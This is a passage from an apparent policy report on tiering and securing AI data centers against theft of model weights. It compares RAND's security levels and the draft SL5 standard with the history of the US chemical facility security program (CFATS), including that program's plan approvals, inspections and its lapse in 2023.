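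| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less skill | Several months, up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, including experts in spying and physical break-ins | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
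| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each security level corresponds to one class.

| Level | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Probably stop amateur attempts (OC1) |
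| **SL2** | Probably stop most professional attacks that are opportunistic or take only moderate effort (OC2) |
| **SL3** | Probably stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
| **SL4** | Probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) |
| **SL5** | Have a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top ones (OC5) |

An SL2 site, then, makes no promise about its own staff.

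To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking a system to steal weights. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND generally assigned a defense to the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could carry out the attack it counters. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

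*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that "likely" in RAND's definitions also needs a number. RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose ten such operations target one site in a year, and the site has a 90 percent chance of stopping each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all ten is about 35 percent. Someone could call that site SL4 even though it would probably lose its weights within the year.

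Another problem with sorting sites by their likely attacker is that the operator can't measure the threat. Intelligence agencies may know who is interested in a site but may not want to tell the operator. An operator left to choose has a financial reason to assume a weak attacker. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recounts that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but a company in that position has a stake in the answer.

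*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's earlier study, people with AI help had shown no statistically significant improvement. RAND's classes can account for some of this change because they describe an operation's capability, regardless of who runs it. A hobbyist whose software works as well as ten professionals belongs in OC3. But more people can then mount OC3 attacks, so a site with SL2 protection is in more danger than before, even though it is still labeled SL2.

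The levels are better suited to setting how much protection a tier requires than to deciding which sites belong in it. RAND did not say which sites need which level. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and a year later Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. The training campus could not comply with a rule that required SL5 tomorrow.

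### Letting the developer choose

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, wrote the draft SL5 standard. The standard applies when an organization has a "covered model," which Thiergart and colleagues define as a frontier model that passes capability thresholds the organization has designated as requiring SL5 protection. They mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. The draft doesn't specify a benchmark or score for the thresholds. Developers must also identify the other things the standard protects, which are research, software, and the data going into and out of the models.

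Letting developers decide whether their models need SL5 is reasonable for a voluntary standard, because they know their models best and the task force wants SL5 to be optional. If a regulator copied the definition into a mandatory rule, each company would decide whether the strictest requirements applied to it. Those requirements are expensive and slow research down, so a company might well decide that its best model falls just short. Under CFATS, facilities reported facts and DHS set the tier. An equivalent rule for AI would have the government set the threshold and developers report test results, with outside evaluators repeating some of the tests.

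The task force's approach has one feature worth keeping, which is that it ties protection to the model. Any system with network access to SL5-protected information must be inside a physically hardened area, regardless of the building's size or electricity use.

### Two rankings of the same three sites

Suppose one regulator sorts data centers into tiers by power. Tier 1 starts at 100 megawatts, Tier 2 at 50 and Tier 3 at 10. Another sorts them by the strongest unpublished model whose full weights are on site. Tier 1 is for the leading models, Tier 2 for models about a year behind them and Tier 3 for anything weaker.

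| | Tier by power | Tier by weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Training campus** | 1 | 1 |
| **Serving site** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cloud site** | 2 | 3 |

The regulators agree about the campus, the least contentious site, but the serving site is harder to classify. The power rule gives it the lightest requirements, although a thief could steal the same 2 terabytes there as at the campus. The cloud site gets stricter requirements than the serving site because its ordinary servers use a lot of electricity. Counting accelerators instead would rank the serving site above the cloud site, but still far below the campus.

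The weights rule is clearly better for theft but worse for loss of service, since it puts the hospitals' computers in the bottom tier. The chemical program estimated the risks of release, theft and sabotage separately, and each AI site similarly needs one tier for theft and another for disruption. Power and accelerator counts would still be useful earlier in the process, for deciding which sites have to report. An out-of-date reporting threshold does less damage than an out-of-date tier, as long as the threshold is low enough to include the serving site. Small sites with stolen or carelessly made copies of the weights would fall below the threshold, so developers should also have to report every place they send their weights.

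### A tier that changes before lunch

Now suppose the developer needs extra capacity for a busy weekend and rents the cloud site's accelerators. On Friday morning it copies in the weights of its best model, 2 terabytes of data, which takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The cloud site has gone from Tier 3 to Tier 1 with the same guards, fences and staff. On Monday the developer deletes the weights, and an inspector who comes once a year never learns that they were there.

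This is the main difference from chemicals. A plant that acquired more chlorine needed trucks and storage space, and it had 60 days to tell DHS. Even at a tenth of that connection speed, someone could copy the weights more than 300 times in 60 days. If the cloud site already has an encrypted copy, the change is faster still, because only the key has to arrive, and it may be 32 bytes long.

Copying weights also adds risk without removing any. A plant that ships out a ton of chlorine has a ton less to lose, but when the developer copies its weights to the cloud site, the campus remains as attractive a target as before and thieves can choose between the two. If the yearly chance of theft is 1 percent at the campus and would be 10 percent at the cloud site, keeping a copy at both raises the total to about 11 percent, assuming the two risks are independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the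 cloud site. For this reason, RAND includes extra, less secure copies in its list of attack routes.

A regulator can't respond to Friday's copy by requiring a more secure building, because some SL5 requirements, such as shielded rooms and special hardware, take years to plan. Even with that groundwork done, the SL5 Task Force only hopes that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The security rating therefore has to come before the weights arrive, the reverse of the order in the chemical program. Officials would rate each site for the most sensitive model it can protect, and developers could send weights only to sites with a high enough rating. The cloud site would keep its Tier 3 rating, and the developer would be in violation for copying the weights there on Friday.

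That rule would be easier to enforce if copying were harder. The draft SL5 standard puts systems with direct access to covered models in isolated "weight enclaves," each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so someone has to carry it, somewhat as they would a physical material such as chlorine. These restrictions would heavily burden sites like the serving site, which send a model's answers to customers all day. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

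## How the chemical program set requirements and approved site plans

After DHS assigned a facility to a tier, the facility had to choose its own security measures and persuade officials that the measures were good enough. Officials could reject a weak plan but could not legally require a particular fix. They therefore had to judge thousands of plans one at a time, and more than five years after issuing the rule they had approved hardly any.

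### A page and a half of law

Until October 2006, the federal government had no authority over security at most chemical plants, though it offered them advice and grants. The Federal Bar Association (2008) attributes the change largely to that autumn's elections. Members of Congress feared criticism for having done nothing in five years, so they agreed with DHS on a page and a half in the department's annual spending bill.

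Section 550 gave DHS six months to issue "risk-based performance standards for security of chemical facilities." Congress excused the department from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments. DHS asked for comments anyway in December 2006, before it issued the rule now in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Section 550 let each facility choose "layered security measures" that together met the standards. DHS could not disapprove a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure," but it could disapprove a plan that failed the standards. Congress replaced Section 550 in December 2014, keeping that prohibition but making disapproval mandatory for plans that fail the standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021), DHS "shall disapprove" such plans, while the 2006 text used "may."

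Suppose the chlorine plant keeps its cylinders in an open yard and its plan doesn't include a fence. DHS can't reject the plan for lacking a fence, but it can reject it because an intruder could reach the cylinders before anyone noticed. The owner can then choose between a fence, motion sensors and a locked building. If the owner can only afford a fence, this differs from a rule requiring one mostly in wording. But the owner can still propose something else, and DHS has to explain why the security the plan provides is inadequate.

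The bar also left owners without a list of measures that would guarantee approval. An owner who built an expensive fence couldn't demand approval because of it, since DHS judged a site's measures in combination.

A 2006 U.S. Senate committee report on an earlier chemical security bill gives the usual argument for performance standards, that a facility can then choose "the most economical and effective means" of protecting itself. That bill would also have required DHS to set such standards for each risk tier. The argument is reasonable for CFATS because the program covered universities and food manufacturers as well as chemical works, and a fence that suits a chemical works may make no sense around a university laboratory.

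### The 18 standards

Most of the 18 standards are a sentence long. They fall roughly into six groups.

| Group | What the facility must do |
|---|---|
| **Intruders** | Secure the perimeter; secure critical assets inside it; control who and what enters; deter, detect and delay an attack |
| **Chemicals** | Secure shipping, receipt and storage; deter theft; deter sabotage by insiders |
| **Computers** | Deter cyber sabotage, including unauthorized access to the systems that control the plant |
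| **Staff** | Train and drill them; check their backgrounds |
| **Alarms and emergencies** | Keep monitoring and warning systems working; plan and rehearse a response; step up security when the threat rises; deal with any specific threat that DHS identifies |
| **Administration** | Report serious incidents; investigate and record incidents and suspicious activity; put someone in charge of security; keep records |

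Every facility had to address all 18 standards, but it could sometimes meet one without security measures because it had nothing that standard covered. A site without computers, for instance, needed no measures against cyber sabotage. The rule let DHS add standards later.

The first standard reads, in full, "Secure and monitor the perimeter of the facility." An owner can't tell from this whether a chain-link fence and a night watchman are enough. DHS gave more detail two years after the rule in CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009), which also includes the program's advice on computer security. For each standard, the guidance describes what DHS would generally expect to find at a compliant facility in each tier and suggests measures that might meet those expectations.

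The suggested measures and targets were not binding, and a notice on every page explains that they are only examples. A facility that met every target was "likely" to comply, and one that met none might still comply. DHS could hardly have made the measures mandatory, since the law barred it from rejecting a plan for lacking one of them.

The guidance is most helpful where it matches security measures to the kind of attack. An attacker who wants to release a toxic gas may not need to enter the site, so DHS suggested strong vehicle barriers, distance around the tanks and no clear line of sight to them. A thief has to get the chemical out, so DHS suggested tracking the stock, never leaving anyone alone with it, inspecting people and vehicles as they leave, and checking that customers are genuine. Vehicle barriers mattered less at sites where theft was the concern, which made up about 90 percent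 of the program in 2013. A saboteur is more likely to use deception than force, so the suggestions included background checks and tamper-resistant storage.

An AI data center could use a similar division, because vehicle barriers that might protect its power supply won't stop an employee from copying the model weights.

### One perimeter in four tiers

The perimeter standard is a good test of how measurable the outcomes were. DHS's main expectations were as follows.

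| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that an intruder crosses unnoticed** | Extremely low | Very low | Low | No level given |
| **Effect on attempted intrusions** | Thwarts most | Thwarts or delays most | Delays a significant portion | Delays a portion |
| **Chance that a vehicle forces its way in** | Very low anywhere on the perimeter | Low anywhere on the perimeter | Reduced anywhere on the perimeter | Reduced at the gates |
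| **Conditions in which monitoring works** | Complete darkness, bad weather, loss of power | Ambient light, bad weather, fluctuating power | Ambient light | None given; patrols may be enough |
| **Example of a barrier** | Fence to industry standards, with a clear zone on both sides | The same | Fence to industry standards | The same |

The first three rows have no numbers, so two inspectors could watch the same fence for a week, disagree about whether the chance of crossing it unnoticed was "very low" or "extremely low," and have no way to prove who was right.

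The monitoring row is easier to check because an inspector can cut the power at night and see whether the cameras still work. For Tier 1, DHS also suggested cameras at every gate and intrusion detection around either the whole perimeter or every critical asset. An inspector can check these with a site map.

The suggested equipment differs less between tiers than the wording of the standards does. For stopping vehicles, DHS gave Tiers 1 and 2 the same examples, including ditches and serpentine barriers outside the gate, so the tiers differ only in whether the likelihood of a vehicle getting through should be "very low" or "low." In one place, the guidance even seems stricter for Tier 4 than for the higher-risk Tier 3. A "reliable" system in Tier 3 has to work in ambient light, while the electronic system suggested for Tier 4 works "during all lighting conditions."

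DHS could have set numerical limits, for example by defining "very low" as a chance below 5 percent. If testers then tried to cross the perimeter 59 times and the guards caught them every time, the facility could claim with about 95 percent confidence that it met the limit, because a system that missed 5 percent of intruders would catch 59 in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A 1 percent limit would require about 299 attempts without a miss. In either case, the result would apply only to intruders who behave like the testers.

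The guidance also contains a more practical yardstick, in a diagram from Sandia National Laboratories that compares the same attack at two facilities. The first has no barriers or sensors at its perimeter. Nobody notices the intruders until six minutes into the attack, when they break through the wall or fence around their target, and the response force arrives too late. The second facility detects them at the outer fence, and the response force arrives in time. A facility stops this kind of attack if

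time the intruders still need after detection > time the response force needs to arrive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes eight minutes and the police take five minutes to arrive once the guards notice it. If the guards notice at minute six, the intruders need only two more minutes and finish before the police arrive. If they notice at minute one, the police arrive with two minutes to spare. A regulator could measure these times with a stopwatch and require a bigger margin in higher tiers. DHS used the diagram as an illustration, not a requirement.

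One obstacle was that DHS had not defined the attacker. The guidance lists attack scenarios, such as an assault team or a vehicle bomb, but DHS stated that facilities did not have to withstand each of them. Without a defined attacker, nobody can say how long an attack would take, since a team with explosives gets through a barrier faster than one person with bolt cutters. RAND's security levels for AI are more useful here because each is tied to an attacker with a stated team size and budget.

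DHS assigned each facility the tier of its riskiest asset but did not require the whole site to meet that tier's standards. If a ten-acre site had one Tier 2 building and nothing else above Tier 4, the owner could put a Tier 2 perimeter around the building and a Tier 4 perimeter around the site. An AI campus with one hall holding model weights and ten halls of ordinary servers could save a good deal of money the same way, provided the networks were separated as thoroughly as the physical perimeters.

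### From vulnerability assessment to approved plan

Suppose the chlorine plant's vulnerability assessment identifies the cylinder yard as a critical asset and finds that drivers leave a side gate open. The plant's site security plan then has to address that weakness and everything else the assessment found, and explain how the plant meets each standard.

The plan could include measures the plant didn't have yet, but DHS wanted evidence that the owner meant to carry them out. According to GAO, a planned measure counted if, for example, it was being designed and had an approved budget, or was already out to bid.

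Officials first reviewed the plan on paper. If it seemed to meet the standards, DHS issued a letter of authorization, which cleared the plan for an inspection but did not approve it. Inspectors then visited the facility to check whether the survey, the assessment and the plan matched what was there. If they matched, DHS sent a letter of approval and the facility had to carry out the plan. Officials told GAO that they regarded an approved plan as a contract. Such plans commonly allowed six to twelve months to install the security measures, and a separate compliance inspection came later.

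If the plan fell short, DHS listed the deficiencies and the plant had to submit a revised version. If the plant failed to fix the deficiencies, DHS could disapprove the plan. The plant could then take its case to a neutral adjudicator and, if it lost, appeal to a senior official in the department.

Facilities in any tier could submit an alternative security program in place of a site security plan, and Tier 4 facilities could also submit one in place of the vulnerability assessment. A company, a trade association or another public authority had already written the program, and DHS could accept it if it provided security equivalent to what the rule required. DHS still inspected the site before approving the program.

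This let a company show equivalence for a whole plan instead of a single measure. It suits companies with many similar sites because they can write the common parts once. Cloud companies would be obvious candidates because they often build data centers to a few standard designs.

DHS could not mandate particular measures, but under the 2014 law, if an alternative program fell short, it could recommend additional measures that would make the program acceptable. Officials could therefore suggest a fence, and an owner who wanted quick approval would probably add one.

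### The approval backlog

Between July and December 2012, more than five years after issuing the rule, DHS approved 18 site security plans. By then it had devoted about $442 million to the program. All 18 were approved conditionally because DHS had not yet decided how facilities should check their staff for links to terrorism.

The program's problems had become public in 2011, when an internal memorandum by its director leaked. The director complained that the program could not hire people with the right skills, that its review process was too complicated and that it had not yet developed a process for compliance inspections. Soon after the program's managers acknowledged the bottleneck in November 2011, DHS introduced an interim review process, but it wasn't much better. Reviewers looked at pieces of each plan one after another, and thousands of plans then had to pass through a single quality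 reviewer. Officials estimated that this process authorized about 60 plans, but those facilities still had to wait for an inspection.

In July 2012 DHS changed the process again. Teams of specialists in physical security, computer security and chemicals began reviewing each plan at the same time, with help from contractors and field inspectors. Officials called this a "quantum leap," but they had not collected data to show how much faster the new process was.

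In early 2013 about 380 plans were somewhere in the review process, and DHS had not started on roughly 3,120 others. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. GAO did the division:

- At 40 a month, 3,120 plans take 78 months, or 6.5 years.
- At 30 a month, they take 104 months, or 8.7 years.

GAO rounded this to between seven and nine years, or eight to ten with compliance inspections included. The estimate assumed a pace that DHS had not yet reached. At the pace of the previous six months, three plans a month, clearing the queue would have taken about 87 years. Officials also thought that later in 2013 they might reach 50 plans a month, which would have cut the wait to a little over five years, but GAO considered that pace too uncertain to use.

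Some of the delay came from Congress's choice of performance standards. Reviewers had to judge whether the layers of security at each site worked together to meet each standard, which takes longer than checking items off a list. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* suggests other likely causes, including the amount of detail that facilities submitted, the quality of DHS's management and the availability of inspectors.

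Approvals sped up a great deal over the next two years while the legal standards stayed the same, which suggests that management was the larger problem.

| | Early 2013 | April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans waiting for review** | about 3,120 | 929 |
| **Plans under review** | about 380 | 270 |
| **Monthly approvals assumed** | 30 to 40 | 80 to 100 |
| **Estimated time to clear the waiting plans** | 7 to 9 years | 9 to 12 months |

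The later estimate was better supported because DHS had actually approved an average of 85 plans a month in 2014, and 90 a month in the second half of that year. In 2016 DHS reported that it had eliminated the backlog, less than four years after GAO's first count.

DHS officials credited many changes for the speedup. The department kept the team reviews, introduced a new case management system in December 2013, and began improving the online forms in March 2014. It also sent facilities better guidance and encouraged alternative security programs. Companies with several regulated sites could reuse documents and procedures from one inspection to the next. Inspectors went out in smaller teams, called facilities beforehand to help them prepare, and helped staff edit the plan during the visit.

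Nobody measured how much each change contributed. Inspectors' help with editing probably mattered, because it let a facility correct a plan on the spot instead of sending it back to Washington for another round of review. But an inspector who has helped write a plan may find it harder to admit later that the plan is bad.

Two other things shortened the queue without any improvement in reviewing. First, facilities left the program. Between early 2013 and April 2015, the number of plans waiting or under review fell by about 2,300. DHS had approved 1,727 plans by then, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall. The rest is close to the 600 or so facilities that officials said were no longer subject to the program's requirements. This calculation is rough because some of those facilities may already have had approved plans, and new facilities joined the program.

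The second was that DHS put off the difficult question of how to check employees against the government's terrorist watch list. It still had not settled this in May 2015, so it approved plans with a warning that it might have to review them again.

A regulator of AI data centers would probably oversee far fewer sites than the chemical program did, but it would need to review their plans faster. A fence plan would still be usable after waiting five years for review, while a plan for protecting an accelerator network might by then describe equipment that the operator had already replaced. The chemical program's record also suggests some simple precautions against delay, such as having specialists read plans together from the start and reviewing the shared parts of a company's plans only once.

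### The expedited program

In December 2014, while the approval queue was still long, Congress let facilities in Tiers 3 and 4 get approval without the usual review if they followed a list of specific measures. A Senate committee expected this to help smaller companies, which often lacked the staff for the usual process. The law gave DHS 180 days to write the list, and DHS published it in May 2015.

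| | Ordinary plan | Expedited plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Eligible tiers** | All four | 3 and 4 |
| **Measures** | The facility's own choice | Those that apply from a list of 157, or explained substitutes |
| **Review** | Officials judge whether the measures together meet the standards | Officials check that the form is complete and any substitutes adequately explained |
| **Visit before approval** | Yes | No |
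| **If the plan is deficient** | The facility revises it | The facility has to use another route |

The requirement to prepare for heightened threats shows the difference. The ordinary standard required a facility to "escalate the level of protective measures for periods of elevated threat." The expedited form had checkboxes for starting extra measures within eight hours of a warning and for rehearsing the response plans at least every two years. A facility that lacked a listed measure could promise to install it within 12 months. The prescriptive list also allowed a substitute if the facility explained how the substitute met the standards.

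The ordinary process did not change. In its notice *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Expedited Approval Program*, DHS promised not to apply the list prescriptively to plans submitted through that process.

By April 2017, two of the 2,496 eligible facilities had used the expedited program. One of them had already left CFATS because DHS no longer considered it high-risk.

Both facilities were small, with a single listed chemical and no staff who knew much about chemical security. They told GAO that they could quickly see from the list of measures what they had to do. The contractor who prepared one of the plans thought the facility had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees.

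DHS did not study why the other facilities did not take part, and had no plans to. GAO instead asked officials and 11 industry organizations. The organizations were not a representative sample, and several had no opinion on some questions, but their answers suggest several explanations.

Timing is probably the main reason few facilities used the expedited program. Before it opened, DHS had already approved plans from 1,463 of the roughly 2,400 facilities in Tiers 3 and 4, or 61 percent. Most of the others had already submitted a plan and had little reason to start again. By June 2016, only 49 facilities in those tiers had yet to submit one. The law also required facilities already in Tier 3 or 4 when the act passed to submit an expedited plan within 330 days, or by mid-November 2015, about five months after the program opened. GAO counted 2,496 eligible facilities, but far fewer had a real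 choice between the expedited and standard routes.

Officials from five of the 11 organizations also said that some or most of the measures on the list were stricter than a Tier 3 or 4 facility should need. One complaint was that a facility using the list had to inspect every vehicle before letting it in, whereas under the ordinary process it could propose to inspect a random share. DHS explained that it could not judge from paperwork whether a facility's random checks were adequate, so it required the facility to check every vehicle.

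Officials in the chemical program had to approve an expedited plan if the form was in order, and they would not see the site until about a year later. They therefore wrote measures that would be adequate even at a site they knew nothing about. An AI regulator that wants to approve data centers from a form will probably have to require stricter measures than it would at a site its inspectors had visited.

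Facilities may also have avoided the program because the owner or operator had to sign a certification under penalty of perjury, and because a mistake in the plan could send the facility back to the ordinary process. The two facilities that used the program said the perjury clause had not worried them. Some facilities may have wanted the inspection before approval, because inspectors gave useful advice.

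Operators were choosing between a plan that most had already finished and a stricter, prescriptive list with a perjury clause attached. The figure of two out of 2,496 therefore doesn't show whether they would prefer performance or prescriptive standards that required the same level of security. Officials from six of the 11 organizations thought the prescriptive measures had discouraged some facilities, while officials from four thought they could attract others, particularly small ones. The two users fit the second view, as do the small gas utilities that told the pipeline regulator they would rather have specific instructions.

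A fair test would have offered facilities both the list and the ordinary route from the program's first day, with similar demands, the same liability and a site visit for each. Many small facilities might then have chosen the list. Facilities that joined later had no finished plan to abandon, so DHS could have learned something from their choices. But by the time GAO reported, DHS had made the ordinary forms shorter and easier to use, which weakened the main reason for choosing the list.

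## What chemical inspections found and what ended when the law lapsed

DHS often approved a site security plan before the facility had installed everything in it, so officials had to return later to check whether the promised fences and alarms were in place. They began these compliance inspections in September 2013, more than six years after DHS issued the rule. They could not have started much sooner, because they had approved hardly any plans before then.

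### The first inspections

A July 2014 Senate report found that DHS had not inspected 3,972 of 4,011 high-risk facilities, or 99 percent, for compliance as of June 30, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

The 99 percent figure understates the inspectors' pace, because most of the 4,011 facilities had no approved plan and could not yet be inspected. DHS had approved 1,727 plans by April 2015 and was approving about 90 a month toward the end of that period. This suggests that it had approved roughly 900 by June 2014, so inspectors had visited about 4 percent of the eligible facilities. Some of the rest still had months to finish the work they had promised.

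| Date | Compliance inspections so far | Facilities with approved plans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 39 | roughly 900 |
| April 2015 | 83 | 1,727 |
| May 2018 | 3,553 | 2,466 |

By February 2015, inspectors had visited 74 facilities and finished reports on 69. (The 83 in the table is the total two months later.) GAO analyzed those 69 reports and, in July, reported that 34 of the facilities (49 percent) had missed a deadline in their own plans for at least one security measure.

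That is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that half the facilities were undefended. If each facility had promised ten measures and had a 93 percent chance of finishing each one on time, about half would have missed at least one deadline (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). The 69 were also not a random sample. Officials told GAO in 2018 that they prioritized inspections partly by tier and by how many new measures a facility had promised. If they did the same in 2014, the first facilities they inspected had more measures to install than most, and so more deadlines they could miss.

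DHS could order a facility to comply, fine it up to $25,000 a day if it disobeyed, and eventually shut it down. It took none of these steps against the 34 facilities. Inspectors recommended enforcement against one of them, but their superiors decided to work with the facility instead. The inspectors also recommended a second inspection at that facility and 12 others, and neither step for the remaining 21. The 34 facilities needed between three weeks and a year of extra time.

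Officials said they got better results by working with facilities than by punishing them, and they may have been right. GAO criticized them for having no written procedure for deciding how much extra time to give a facility or for making sure it finished. Owners might not have understood why one facility received a year and another three weeks.

### From half to less than 1 percent

The number of compliance inspections then rose from 50 in fiscal year 2014 to 1,571 in fiscal year 2017. In August 2018, GAO reported that less than 1 percent of the inspections in those four years had led DHS to determine that a facility was not complying.

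The earlier noncompliance figure of 49 percent and the later one of less than 1 percent almost certainly count different things, so they can't be compared directly. DHS carried out 2,828 inspections in the four years, and the 34 facilities from GAO's earlier report would alone make up about 1.2 percent of them. The later figure seems to cover only formal findings of noncompliance and to leave out facilities that were late and received more time. Compliance may well have improved, but GAO did not repeat its count of facilities with late or missing measures.

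By May 2018, DHS had conducted 3,553 compliance inspections and issued two orders for corrective action as a result, both to Tier 4 facilities. One facility's plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of the cage that held its chemicals, but inspectors could find neither. At the other, inspectors could not confirm that the intrusion alarm worked, and an outsider may have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check. Both facilities fixed the problems. DHS also issued five orders to four facilities that had failed to submit a survey or an acceptable plan, with penalties totaling $38,691.88, less than the maximum fine for two days of a single violation.

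The inspections were thorough in some ways. GAO staff went along on two and watched the inspectors test key cards, check a fence for holes, ask for a demonstration of a chemical delivery, and interview the local police and fire departments about the emergency plan. But inspectors phoned ahead to help the facility prepare, and GAO describes no attempt to get in unannounced. Announced visits are a poor way to find everyday lapses, such as the night shift propping the gate open.

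Loosely worded outcomes also caused trouble during inspections. Representatives of 3 of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed said that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS replied that sites differ, and that an inspector might advise a large campus to put barriers around its chemicals instead of fencing the whole perimeter. This explanation is reasonable but doesn't rule out inconsistency, because two inspectors could also give different advice to the same campus.

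### Whether the program reduced risk

DHS's early measure of success had a serious flaw. For facilities in Tiers 1 and 2, it reported

standards met, or due to be met by now ÷ standards that apply.

Suppose a plant subject to all 18 standards met 12 of them before the program existed and promised to meet the other six by June. In July, DHS would count 18 out of 18, or 100 percent. If an inspector found in August that the plant had done none of the promised work, DHS would still leave the figure at 100 percent. The true figure would be 67 percent, none of it due to the program.

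Officials said they created the measure before they had any inspection results. They also found it hard to say what the program had caused, because some owners might have improved security in anticipation of the rule. After GAO objected, DHS agreed to count a planned security measure only once officials had verified it.

DHS has also claimed an almost 60 percent rise in security measures at the facilities it regulated. The claim is probably based on a scoring method that officials began developing in 2016. They gave each facility points for detection, delay, response, computer security and security management. A chain-link fence and a vinyl fence, for example, could earn different numbers of points. Officials then compared the total for the first plan the facility submitted with the total for the plan they finally approved.

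A plant whose score rose from 50 points to 80 would show a 60 percent increase. The extra 30 points could come from an alarm and a stronger cage around the chlorine, which would make theft harder, or from better training records and computer security, which would do little to stop a thief with bolt cutters. The total would be the same either way, which is why GAO found in 2018 that the method did not measure any reduction in vulnerability. DHS officials agreed that they had not designed it to measure risk.

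GAO suggested scoring each facility's vulnerability when it submitted its first plan and again after inspectors had verified the improvements. DHS accepted the recommendation but warned that it would be hard to establish how vulnerable a facility had been before it joined the program. Such a score would still be a judgment about attacks that nobody had attempted, but it would reflect vulnerability more directly than a count of fences.

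The best evidence for the program is more modest. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found unmonitored intrusion alarms, weak controls over mislabeled chemicals, and missing background checks. Facilities presumably fixed many of these weaknesses because an inspector was coming back. It is reasonable to think the program made theft and sabotage somewhat harder at the sites it covered, but the record doesn't show how much harder, or whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere.

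### The votes of July 2023

Congress had never made the program permanent, and its authority was due to expire on July 27, 2023. The House bill to extend it only changed "2023" to "2025" in the existing law.

Even supporters thought the program needed improvement, according to the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023). Representative Donald Payne, a Democrat from New Jersey, said that it had longstanding, well-documented problems and that his party had offered ten small amendments in committee, on matters such as training inspectors and sharing information with firefighters. Republicans rejected them, he said, because they feared that any change would cause trouble in the Senate. Payne praised the rules as "flexible, nonprescriptive, and focused on outcomes" and said that this was why the regulated companies supported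 them. He also credited the program with halving the number of high-risk facilities, although that number fell partly because plants closed or moved their chemicals.

The House passed the bill on July 25 by 409 votes to 1, as Chemical Facility Security News (2023) reported. The next afternoon, Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single objection stops. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) records the exchange.

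Paul complained that the committee responsible for the program had held no hearing on whether it worked. His complaint was reasonable given what GAO had found five years earlier. Peters answered by listing what DHS would no longer be able to do. That was a good argument for acting quickly, but it wasn't evidence that the program worked.

Paul also argued that companies would protect their plants anyway. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, he said, the owner of a $100 million plant bought insurance, and the insurer required a fence. This argument is plausible for attacks that would destroy the plant but much weaker for theft, the main concern at most of the regulated sites. Losing a few hundred pounds of hydrogen peroxide costs the owner very little, but a bomb made from it could kill people hundreds of miles away. Neither the owner nor the insurer has much reason to pay to prevent that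 harm unless a court might hold them liable.

Paul's third objection was that the rules were costly for businesses and kept new firms out of the industry. Peters had already named companies and trade groups that wanted a five-year extension, including Dow, BASF, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Agricultural Retailers Association. Paul answered that big companies often like regulation because they can afford compliance staff and their smaller competitors can't. The industry's support therefore doesn't settle whether the rules were too costly, but Paul offered no figures for small firms.

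Finally, he said that GAO had found much of the program to duplicate the work of other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes a narrower finding. GAO's 2021 report compared CFATS with eight other federal programs and found that six had some requirements that duplicated CFATS requirements at certain facilities. It also found possible gaps, because Congress had exempted some types of facilities from CFATS. These findings support accepting another agency's paperwork where the rules overlap, but they hardly justify dropping the rules at sites that no other program covers.

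The extension failed because of a dispute over another bill, not because of these arguments. Paul offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require a check of every new bill for overlap with existing programs. Peters refused, saying that several committees had concerns about that bill and that the Senate should not let the program expire over something "completely unrelated." Paul then objected to the extension. The Senate soon left for its summer recess, and the program's authority ran out.

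The CFATS program would have lasted until July 27, 2025 if Paul had not objected, according to Industrial Cyber's *US Senate fails to reauthorize CFATS program, affecting chemical facility security measures* (2023). Congress would then have had to reauthorize it again to keep it running.

### Three years without the program

CISA suspended enforcement as soon as the authority ended, and facilities no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their approved security plans. Officials told GAO that the agency could no longer identify high-risk facilities, require security assessments, or act on the weaknesses it found. Owners now decide how much security they need.

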